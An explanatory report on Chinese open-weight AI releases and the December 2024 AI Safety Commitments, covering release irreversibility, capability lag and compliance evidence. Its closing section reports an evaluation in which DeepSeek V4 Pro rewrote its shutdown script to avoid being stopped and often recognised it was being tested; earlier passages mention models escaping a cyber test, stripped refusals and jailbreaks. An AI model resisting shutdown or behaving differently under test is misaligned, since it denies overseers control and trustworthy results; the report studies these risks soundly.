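# Chinese open-weight AI developers and the December 2024 AI Safety Commitments

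## Who publishes model weights in China, and why can a release not be undone?

A trained large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine what it produces in response to any input. The leading American developers keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access. Several Chinese developers publish theirs online, where anyone can download, run and modify them. The usual English term for such models is "open-weight". Chinese companies and officials mostly write "open source", although the developers rarely publish the training data or code needed to rebuild the models from scratch.

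DeepSeek, Alibaba (which calls its models Qwen) and Zhipu (which also uses the name Z.ai) are three of the most prominent Chinese publishers of model weights. All three signed the AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises that a Chinese industry alliance launched in December 2024. A developer has to keep most of a safety promise about a published model before the release, because it can do very little afterwards.

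### What changes when the weights are public

People who use a hosted model send requests to the developer's servers through a website or an application programming interface (API). The developer can see this traffic, screen requests with a second program, ban accounts, fix a weakness soon after somebody finds it, or withdraw the model. These provider-side safeguards work only because all requests and answers pass through the developer's servers.

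The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently loses control of a model once it is downloaded, because copies can circulate on private machines that nobody monitors and the developer can neither ban a user nor recall a file. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that open-weight models come with "no undo button".

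After publication, the only safeguards that remain are those the developer trained into the weights, chiefly a tendency to refuse harmful requests. AISI notes that further training can remove this tendency, often easily. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for harmless purposes, and standard tests often failed to detect the change.

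A developer can prohibit some uses in the licence that comes with the weights, but those prohibitions are hard to enforce. Meta's licence banned military use of its open models, and Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

Hardware limits who can exploit a release. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of machines to run at full capacity. But this barrier depends on money rather than intent, and it doesn't give the developer back any control over the model.

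### Three developers and their reasons

DeepSeek, a start-up from Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model trained to reason step by step. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the release set off a one-day loss at the chip maker Nvidia, the largest for a single company in US stock market history. It also reports that DeepSeek limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use of its V3 model in December 2024, but released R1 a month later under the MIT licence, which allows practically any use. According to its own release list, DeepSeek followed with V3.1 and V3.2 later in 2025, a preview of V4 in April 2026, the finished V4-Pro in August and V4.1-Flash in the autumn.

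DeepSeek defends openness on principle. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports the company's argument that open distribution speeds up research, drives innovation and lets outsiders inspect how a model behaves. Openness also has practical benefits. Webster observes that a celebrated open release helps a Chinese start-up attract investors and staff, and that a firm short of advanced chips struggles to serve millions of users while it trains its next model. Letting other companies host the model reduces that strain.

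Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019. It published GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6 in 2025, GLM-5 in February 2026 and GLM-5.2 on 16 June. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also reports that Zhipu had revenue of $105 million in 2025, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at about $7 billion, and was worth $65 billion by mid-July. A company in that position depends on its reputation, and Zhipu built its own through open releases. But it has not treated openness as an absolute rule. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports that Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie wrote in the *People's Daily* in 2025 that the industry needs open and closed source as "two legs". In August 2026, Zhipu announced that it would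 delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Alibaba, a giant with a large cloud business, has the least steady record on openness of the three. In September 2025 its Qwen models overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Alibaba released that year's Qwen3 generation under Apache 2.0, another very permissive licence. But in 2026 it offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API, and it kept Qwen 3.7 closed as well. On 19 July it announced that Qwen 3.8 would be open. It launched a hosted version of Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*) and released the weights on 13 August.

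Tencent Tech's (腾讯科技) *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同* reports that Alibaba had from early on released open models alongside larger closed ones labelled "Max", and that Qwen 3.8 was the first Max model whose weights it published. Many observers called the release a return to open weights, which it was in the sense that Alibaba's best model was downloadable again. The open version handles only text, while the hosted one also accepts images and comes with built-in tools. A custom licence replaces Apache 2.0. It requires a company to get Alibaba's permission for commercial use if the company sells access to hosted models or an AI work assistant and its group revenue exceeds $50 million over twelve months. These terms protect Alibaba's income but would not slow down a criminal.

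Alibaba did not keep releasing the weights of its new top models for long. On 16 November it launched Qwen4-Max with closed weights and promised to release smaller versions of the series soon (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*).

Outsiders have made informed guesses about the reasons for both changes of course. Webster thinks business is the most likely explanation for Qwen 3.6, since a cloud provider has the machines to serve users itself and wants to sell them other services. The Strategist attributes the reopening with Qwen 3.8 to a speech two days earlier in which Xi Jinping called for "open source and openness".

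### How far the open models trail

Open models lag behind closed ones, which gives defenders some warning. If a closed model can do something dangerous today, the lag is roughly how long defenders have before a similar ability may be available in an open model that nobody can supervise.

AISI measured the lag in hacking ability in July 2026. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged in difficulty from technically minded beginner to expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also tested the models on simulated networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps through a corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. From these results, AISI estimated an overall lag of 4 to 7 months, down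 from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI trusts the network result less because it has fewer networks than tasks and the networks had no active defenders.

CAISI also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 on hacking, but in overall ability it placed GLM-5.2 level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months old. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly eight months behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

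The most recent figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from another Chinese start-up, Moonshot. It was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its weights were released a month earlier. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release.

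The lag is therefore three months on general ability and perhaps somewhat more on hacking. The general index cannot establish the lag on hacking, but Webster reports that a joint US–UK analysis in the summer of 2026 found top Chinese models, including the earlier Kimi K3, still significantly behind the American leaders in hacking skill. A short lag also doesn't guarantee that open models will match every jump. AISI saw two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, make unusually large advances in April 2026, and it declined to predict whether open models would repeat them on the same schedule.

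### The case for openness and the case against

AISI worries about open weights but acknowledges that they have real advantages. An organisation can run the model privately, without sending data to the provider, and adapt it to its own work. Nobody else can change or discontinue its copy. Some safety research is only possible with access to the weights. Low cost is also a large part of the appeal. At advertised prices, one long attack run in AISI's tests cost about $85 with either of the Claude Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

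The favourite example of the advocates is an incident at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Experimental OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the company's systems. According to Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hugging Face first asked commercial American models to help investigate, and they refused to analyse some of the malicious code. It turned to a Chinese open model instead. Wei (2026), in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, identifies it as GLM-5.2, running on local machines. (Wei's is an opinion piece, and its headline claims more than its text, in which the model analysed the attack and supported the response.)

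In this example, the victim of an attack needed a tool that no distant provider could restrict, and had one. But attackers can use such tools just as freely. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved developing working exploits for software flaws, the model refused none of them, even though nobody had tampered with its safeguards.

The deeper disagreement is about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, tells Hall that restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable abilities from malicious actors elsewhere once capable models are freely available. This seems right for a middling model, but it is much less persuasive for the strongest open model in the world, which by definition offers something no other open model does. GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open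 model in June 2026.

Webster argues more convincingly for calm, pointing out that an attacker needs skill, computing power and a motive as well as a model. How long that holds depends on how much of the skill models come to supply, which AISI tries to measure with its simulated networks. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but they warned against treating this as proof of safety. By the time such misuse shows that a model is dangerous, its developer will already have published the weights.

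### Five tests for a release policy

Many developers now have a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do if a model has them. Anthropic calls its own a Responsible Scaling Policy. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Under these frameworks, the developer usually commits to adding a particular safeguard if a model turns out to have a particular capability. For a hosted model, the safeguard can be a filter, which the developer can improve after release. Most such safeguards are unavailable for published weights, so a framework can cover hosted services thoroughly and still contain no useful guidance on whether to publish. There was also no common standard when Özcan and colleagues surveyed the field, so one company could freely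 publish a model that another would have considered too dangerous to open.

Irreversibility suggests five questions to ask of any developer that releases weights.

1. Does it test the model as an attacker could modify it? Refusals can hide an ability without removing it, and people who download the model can strip them out. Even government testers do not always go this far. CAISI tested no version of GLM-5.2 with the built-in safeguards removed, and it describes its misuse results as a lower bound.

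2. Does it set a threshold above which it withholds the weights? The provider of a hosted model can start loosely and tighten up as problems appear. A publisher of weights decides once, usually with competitors close behind, and a line drawn in advance is harder to talk oneself out of.

3. Does it approve weight release separately from hosting? A hosted service may be acceptably safe because of filters and account bans, and none of those come with the download. DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026 does require two approvals, as ChinaTechNews reports.

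4. Does it leave a margin for later improvements by users? Weights stay in circulation while the tools around them get better. Bengio and colleagues find that gains in ability come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, and with open weights outsiders can apply such techniques too. AISI made no special effort to draw out the best performance from the open models it tested, and says that it probably underestimated them slightly. A model that sits just under a threshold on release day may be over it a year later.

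5. Does it say who decides, and on what published evidence? Outside criticism of a hosted model can still lead to a fix. Criticism of published weights comes too late unless the evidence is public before the release, or at least early enough to affect the next one. Alibaba closed, opened and again closed its best model within a single year, and Webster could only guess at its reasons for keeping Qwen 3.6 behind the API.

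## What did 17 Chinese companies promise in December 2024?

On 24 December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a Chinese industry body, launched the AI Safety Commitments with 17 companies as the first signatories. The six commitments fill little more than a page, and one seven-word clause deals with openness.

The alliance has close ties to the state. It works with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, argues that the ministry's backing gives the promises particular weight. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that reports on AI safety in China, called them Chinese industry's strongest collective position on the subject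 so far, but its *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) also points out that nobody can enforce them.

### The signatories

The English list of signatories to the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) uses registered company names, some translated literally, so a search for "DeepSeek" finds nothing. DeepSeek appears as "Beijing DeepQuest AI Basic Technology Research" because its Chinese name means something like "deep quest". "Beijing Volcano Engine Technology" is the cloud arm of ByteDance, which owns TikTok. "Shanghai Xiyu Technology" and "Beijing Zero One Everything" are the start-ups MiniMax and 01.AI. Alibaba, Zhipu, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei are easier to recognize. The others are SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek, Fourth Paradigm, Ant, the security firm 360, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary.

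Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is not on the list, nor was it among the five more companies that had joined the commitments by July 2025. Singer already counted it among the rivals of OpenAI's o1 model in January 2025, and its absence has since become much more serious. Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026), K3 displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a popular coding leaderboard within a day, which no Chinese model had done before.

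### The six commitments

Most of the commitments combine steps a developer can take before it publishes a model's weights with steps that make sense only while it hosts the model.

1. **Safety teams and risk management.** Each company puts someone in charge of safety, sets up a specialised team and defines its own "realistic" risk baselines. It can do all of this before a release. It also promises to manage risks throughout development and deployment, but once the weights are public, other people do much of the deploying.

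2. **Safety testing.** Companies promise to red-team a model, which means having experts attack it to find its weaknesses, before they release or update it. This acts in time, and for open weights it is probably the most useful promise of the six. But the priorities are odd if the worry is severe misuse. They are general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, plus performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law, where a faulty model could hurt the people relying on it. There is no mention of hacking or biological weapons, where a model that works well is the problem. Nor does a bad test result oblige a company to do anything in particular.

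3. **Data security.** Companies promise to catch poisoned training data, which somebody has tampered with in order to corrupt the model. For open weights, they have to do this before release. The remaining duties concern operational data: companies must encrypt it and control access to business secrets, private information and files that users upload. They can do this only on their own systems. A hospital that runs Qwen on its own machines has to protect its patients' data itself. The English text also includes a promise to prevent "unauthorized outputs", which sounds like a general guard against harmful answers. In Chinese, the phrase refers only to leaks of these secrets and private data.

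4. **Infrastructure security.** Companies monitor the hardware and software that run their AI systems, simulate break-ins and prepare for emergencies. This presupposes that the developer runs the system. A response team can take a compromised server offline, but it can't do anything about a copy on an attacker's computer. Good security does help a company that hosts a model first and publishes the weights later, since a thief could otherwise make the second decision for it. The commitment doesn't mention theft of weights, though.

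5. **Transparency.** Companies promise to disclose how they govern safety, what their models can and can't do, and what the risks are. They may do so through model documentation, which can accompany the weights wherever they go, or through service agreements, which reach only the customers of a hosted service. There is no deadline. A company could publish the weights first and its account of the risks later.

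6. **Frontier research.** Companies promise to study the risks of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and of embodied AI, such as robots, and to share what they find. The risks include bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements". Such research could inform the decision to publish some future model, but no release has to wait for it.

### The clause on open source

The seven words on openness, "adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives", are in the first commitment. The slightly different Chinese wording, 开源时采取相应的安全措施, literally means "when open-sourcing, take corresponding safety measures". The Chinese wording is from the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), an update that CnAISDA, a network of Chinese research institutions, issued in both languages in July 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025)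 reports that the update left the first five commitments unchanged.

The Chinese text is a little more helpful than the English. "When open-sourcing" puts the duty at the moment of release, about the last point at which a developer can still do anything, whereas the English "initiative" could go on for years. It is unclear what the "corresponding" measures should correspond to, but the clause directly follows the promise to set risk baselines, so a generous reader could take it to mean that greater risks call for stricter measures. On that reading, a company might even conclude that the only suitable measure for a very dangerous model is to keep it closed.

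The phrase "when open-sourcing" presupposes that the company will publish the model. The clause contains no specific measure, no threshold and no condition under which a company should withhold the weights. A company could arguably comply by putting a warning in the documentation.

The clause and the commitments around it therefore do poorly on the five tests for a release policy. Companies promise red-teaming, but not on versions of the model whose refusals an attacker has removed. They set their own baselines, with no stated consequence for exceeding them, and leave no margin for improvements that users make after release. The text comes closest to passing on separate approval for weight release, because it at least treats openness as needing its own measures, but it doesn't require a separate decision. As for who decides, every company must have a head of safety, but that person needn't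 have any say over release, and the evidence needn't be public beforehand.

A single page that had to suit both a chatbot start-up and a telephone company could not contain a full release policy. The clause leaves each company free to write a strict policy or none at all.

### What the Seoul Commitments add

Seven months earlier, 16 companies had agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), usually called the Seoul Commitments. Singer finds strong similarities between the two texts, including some identical language, and thinks the Seoul Commitments directly inspired the Chinese version. Both include red-teaming, transparency and research. The Chinese text is more detailed on data and infrastructure, and includes the line on open source, which the Seoul text lacks.

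The Seoul commitments instead include a rule for stopping. Each signatory promises to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, check how close its models are to those thresholds, and explain how it will keep the risk below them. If it can't keep the risk below them, it promises in the extreme case "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

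This rule fits open weights rather well, even though the text mentions only unreleased weights, which companies should protect from theft. Signatories have to consider foreseeable misuse and how well their safeguards work, and any developer can foresee that some users will remove the refusals from a downloadable model. A company that applied the rule honestly would therefore count only the safeguards that still work after a download, and would keep the weights private if those weren't enough. The signatories evidently didn't see this as a ban on openness, since they include Meta and Mistral, which both publish weights, and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the institute's chief executive reaffirmed its commitment to open-sourcing its language models.

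Unlike the Chinese commitments, the Seoul Commitments apply only to "frontier" models, which match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A strict reading could exempt an open model that is a few months behind the best closed models, even if it is the most powerful model anyone can download.

Three Chinese companies had signed the Seoul Commitments by 7 February 2025: Zhipu, which was among the original 16 signatories, and MiniMax and 01.AI, which joined later (MLex, 2025). DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed, so Zhipu was the only one of the three developers discussed here that had promised to hold back a model if it couldn't contain the risks. Singer reports that the organisers approached Chinese companies before the Seoul summit, and he cautions against reading their absence as a lack of interest.

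Singer suggests that the Chinese text left out the thresholds for economic reasons. Beijing wants AI to stimulate growth, and after its crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic, it is anxious not to appear to be overregulating. Red lines could give that impression. This is an educated guess, but it fits what CAICT did next. When CAICT asked the signatories for details of their safety work in early 2025, it referred them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frontier safety frameworks, both of which rely on thresholds. CAICT apparently had no objection to thresholds, so the omission looks more like reluctance to make companies commit to them.

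Singer also suggests taking vague Chinese pledges seriously because the alliance's earlier ones came before regulation. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups under CAICT officials made recommendations and drafted a pledge on industry self-discipline. He says these recommendations became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, which *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) dates to 2021 and 2022.

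The 2024 commitments may be going the same way, at least on testing. On 29 June 2026 a meeting of the State Council, China's cabinet, called for better rules on AI testing and certification. Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) interprets this as preparation for controls on model releases. There are fewer signs of movement on openness. Webster infers that Beijing was willing to accept the risks of publishing models as strong as DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. A testing regime could still change that if officials required different results for downloadable models than for hosted ones.

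### The July 2025 update and DeepSeek's absence

CAICT and other members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) presented the updated Framework on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The network describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of other countries. Singer and colleagues found that it mainly represents China abroad and does not itself test models.

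The update changed the sixth commitment and added a seventh. Companies now promise to assess how people could abuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent abuse in high-risk situations. The Framework doesn't define either term. At the same session, Yu warned about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, which gives some idea of what CAICT was worried about. The update also dropped the references to agents, embodied AI and "uncontrollable elements". The seventh commitment covers public education in AI and international cooperation, including the exchange of experience in managing risks.

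The promise on misuse should matter a great deal for open weights, because a company has to find any dangerous ability before it publishes them, and then either remove the ability or withhold the model. Yet the open-source clause changed only in its English version, which now uses "security and safety measures" for the same Chinese word, even though Concordia AI noted that the Shanghai conference's action plan called for safety guidelines for open-source communities.

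*Is China Serious About AI Safety* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) describes DeepSeek as "conspicuously absent" from the second round of commitments and treats this as a warning sign. The text of the Framework gives little support for this. Companies made the December 2024 promises, and their names appeared at the end. The initiators in July 2025 were the members of CnAISDA. Concordia AI's list of its founding members includes universities, research institutes, state-backed laboratories and government think tanks, but no AI companies. Alibaba and Zhipu were also missing from the initiators, and the version of the Framework that CAICT published has no list of corporate signatories.

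CAICT and the AIIA launched a website around the same time. According to Concordia AI, it listed five companies (Honor, Vivo, ZTE, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin) as joining the original 17, which included DeepSeek. CAICT also announced that it would put the Framework into practice with "the signatory companies", so it seems to have regarded the existing signatories as participants.

A reader commenting under the article by Elmgren and colleagues describes the second round as a plan for the alliance's future work that no company had yet signed, and adds that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the first round. The commenter is right that a company's absence means little if companies weren't asked to sign, though "work plan" is a strange name for a document full of commitments.

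DeepSeek's absence is very weak evidence about its attitude to safety unless a separate list of companies that endorsed the new version includes its competitors but not DeepSeek. It is unclear whether any of the original 17 accepted the additions on misuse and international cooperation. The open-source clause is in both versions, and DeepSeek signed it in December 2024.

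## What do Concordia AI's reports and other evidence show about compliance?

Nobody audits compliance with the AI Safety Commitments, so outsiders have to judge it from what the companies disclose and how their models perform in tests. Much of this evidence comes from Concordia AI, which knows the Chinese industry well but also works for parts of it.

### Concordia AI's surveys

Concordia AI combines research on AI risks with conferences, policy work and consulting. It also has contacts in America. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a delegation briefed technical staff at OpenAI's headquarters in October 2026.

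Concordia AI's State of AI Safety in China series began in October 2023 with a report of about 160 pages. According to *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, the aim was to improve foreigners' limited understanding of what China thinks and does about AI safety. An update followed in May 2024, and the 2026 edition came out on 14 July with an interactive website.

The 2024 edition, *The State of AI Safety in China*, covers research, regulation, diplomacy, company practice and opinion. Its evidence on research is a dataset of papers with substantial contributions from Chinese authors. Concordia AI counted nearly 15 papers a month on the safety of the most advanced models, up from about 6 a month in the preceding seven months. It used the last two or three names on each paper, usually the senior researchers, to identify the 11 most important research groups. The majority were at universities.

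The monthly count of papers has kept growing, to about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). This growth is good news for Chinese safety research, but it is weak evidence of whether the signatories have kept their promise to do such research, since universities still account for most of the groups.

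The 2024 survey is also of limited use as a check on companies because it covered safety but not security. The Chinese word 安全 means both, but Concordia AI chose to leave out data security, the physical security of AI facilities and the protection of weights from theft. Two of the six commitments, on data and infrastructure, deal mostly with those subjects.

*The State of AI Safety in China* describes several influential industry associations whose AI safety and security projects dealt mainly with content and data. The commitments, made seven months later, kept much of that emphasis. By the autumn of 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, had more to report about individual companies. ByteDance had a new safety department. DeepSeek was working on reward hacking, in which an AI agent scores well without doing its task properly. Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 in stages, and Moonshot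 had taken steps to curb the use of Kimi for cyber offence.

A safety department or a delayed release matters more than an association's committee. But Moonshot did not sign the commitments, so it is hard to credit them with the change. Government pressure could explain it, or developers' worry about how good their models had become at hacking.

### What the companies told CAICT

CAICT gave the signatories until 15 March 2025 to answer its request for details of their safety work. According to Concordia AI, CAICT asked how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used to evaluate safety, and encouraged them to share their methods for assessing risk. These questions match the first two commitments. Concordia AI's description of the request doesn't mention anything related to the clause on open source.

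CAICT planned to compile good practices that other companies could follow, not to find out which companies had fallen short. Concordia AI saw the request as a sign of serious intentions. That seems a fair judgement of CAICT, but the request can't show whether any company did what it had promised.

Disclosures followed in July 2025. DeepSeek's was among them, according to the reader's comment on Elmgren and colleagues' article, but it is unclear how much Alibaba and Zhipu disclosed.

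Even a detailed disclosure would leave the important questions unanswered. A company can truthfully report that it has a safety team and a red-teaming process without revealing whether the team has ever stopped or delayed a release, how bad the test results were, or whether testing finished before the weights went online. For open-weight models, the timing of the tests matters most, and outsiders would need dated test records to verify it.

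CAICT also tests models itself. Around the end of 2025, it found that most of the coding models it examined lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The commitments don't mention hacking, so this wasn't strictly a breach, but it suggests that the signatories' general promise to test for safety had not solved the problem a year later. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that CAICT extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks in February 2026.

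These tests could eventually become the missing audit. For now, ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that companies register to take part, so a company that expects to do badly can presumably stay away. CAICT is also the secretariat of the alliance to which the companies belong, so naming one that broke its commitments would be awkward.

### What the companies published

SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), it found published safety results that it could match to the specific model for 31 of them. Only nine of those had results available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models, and the other 13 had some disclosure but no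 matching result.

The 3.6% figure is a poor measure of compliance. The count starts almost four years before the commitments, and two of the nine developers it covers, Moonshot and StepFun, did not sign them. Companies could also have tested privately, as China Economic Review notes. That would satisfy the second commitment, which requires testing but not publication.

The denominator is also a problem, because the 857 models include many minor releases. The nine companies released about 95 models each on average, too many for all of them to be major. Developers often publish a model in several sizes and variants, and they aren't expected to write a full safety report for each one. If only one release in ten were a major new model, and all the published results were for those models, about 36% of the major models would have a result, and about 10% would have had one by launch day.

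Counting every variant is therefore very misleading. But even on this very generous assumption, developers released nine out of ten important models without a published result, and the total of nine results published by launch doesn't depend on how variants are counted. The other 22 results came after launch, too late to inform a decision to publish weights. The companies may not have broken a promise, though, because the transparency commitment has no deadline.

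The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, looks at a wider range of evidence. For the summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The three Chinese developers scored poorly, as the table shows. It includes Anthropic, the highest-ranked company, for comparison.

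| | Zhipu | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | D− | D− | F | C+ |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C− | C− | D− | B− |
| Safety frameworks | D− | D− | F | B− |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D− | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D− | B+ |

Zhipu's and DeepSeek's overall grades had both fallen from a D in the previous edition. xAI and the French company Mistral also failed, and Mistral came last, so failing grades weren't limited to Chinese companies.

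The experts praised Zhipu as more transparent than its Chinese peers, with some useful arrangements for responding to incidents. They also credited Alibaba with having both its Qwen team and its security team work on safety, which is at least some evidence that it is meeting the first commitment. The Future of Life Institute lists no such progress for DeepSeek.

It also says that none of the three had published a safety framework, and that their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership. That explains how Zhipu and Alibaba could get a D− for safety frameworks without having published one.

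In a November 2025 entry, the institute credited Zhipu with a published framework, but other writers maintained that no Chinese signatory of the Seoul Commitments had one. The institute's new index supports their view. The institute now asks Zhipu for a "full" framework, so the earlier entry may have counted a partial document, or it may have been a mistake.

Of the three developers, Zhipu most clearly broke a promise. It signed the Seoul Commitments, which committed it to publishing a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, and it still had none sixteen months later. DeepSeek and Alibaba had made no such promise, and the AIIA's text doesn't require a published framework. DeepSeek released its own policy in December 2026, too late to be included in the index.

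There are reasons to be cautious about the grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk. Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't answer its survey, so the experts judged them mostly on public material and could have missed private work. Zhipu did answer the survey but still received an F for risk assessment.

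### The risk monitor

Concordia AI also tests the models directly. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform runs the same kinds of tests on models from many developers, Chinese and foreign, and tracks the results over time. The tests cover cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, in which a model acts in ways its operators can't correct or stop.

Each domain has a Risk Index, which rises with a model's dangerous abilities and falls with better safeguards, so a very capable model can have a low index if it reliably refuses harmful requests. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices in the first report, which covered the third quarter of 2025.

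*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that the highest index reached by any model rose over the year by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. This maximum can never fall, and a single bad model can raise it, so it doesn't show how the average model is doing. It is still worth tracking for open-weight models, because an attacker can choose the worst one available.

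The cyber offence indices of the DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax model families rose early and then declined. On its face, this is the best evidence that some signatories were doing better. New models rarely get worse at programming, so the most likely reason for the decline is that the models refused more often.

Users can strip refusals from a downloaded model, so a decline of this kind is much less progress for published weights than for a hosted service. The DeepSeek and Qwen versions from the peak are also still in circulation.

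Concordia AI's first-quarter report, published in May 2026, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. On 19 July, Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. By August it had reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

This rise may not be comparable with the 2025 percentages, because a new version of the platform may measure things differently. If most of the rise is real, the models' abilities must have grown much faster than their safeguards improved, which would be especially concerning for open-weight models.

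### The test that DeepSeek paid for

In November 2026 Concordia AI published an evaluation that DeepSeek had commissioned. It covered a single model, the version of DeepSeek V4 Pro dated 13 August, and assessed cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and whether the model could escape human control. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) presents the evaluation as a test of the last of these.

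The testers compared the model with its April predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They ran the model with and without additional provider-side safeguards.

Most of the findings on ability are fairly reassuring. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) puts the model below the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas. The model can help people find and exploit software flaws but can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beats human baselines on some tests and could help with practical problems in the laboratory. The release probably added little risk if stronger open models were already available, and Kimi K3 had been out since July.

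The results on safeguards are more worrying. In one set of tests, the model could edit the script that was supposed to shut it down. It rewrote the script to avoid shutdown in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them.

The guardrails thus prevented about 70% of the interference, but they aren't included when someone downloads the model. Someone who runs it on their own machines starts closer to the 40% figure unless they build their own guardrails. A careful company might do that, but a hobbyist who leaves an agent running overnight probably won't, and an attacker has no reason to.

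Concordia AI advises caution with these results because the model frequently recognised that it was being tested, including on the shutdown tests. A model that notices a test might behave better than usual or treat the test as a game, so neither rate can be used to estimate how often it would resist shutdown in ordinary use. The difference between the two conditions is probably more informative than the rates themselves, though awareness of the test could have affected that as well. Even if the model did resist, the operator could still cut the power, and Concordia AI found that the model had only limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act secretly over long periods.

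The evaluation also found that the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when testers used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and adapted them to its responses. Guardrails improved its resistance by between 18.2 and 47.3 points, but people who download the model don't get that protection. The improvement was largest in biology, the area where a mistake could be most serious.

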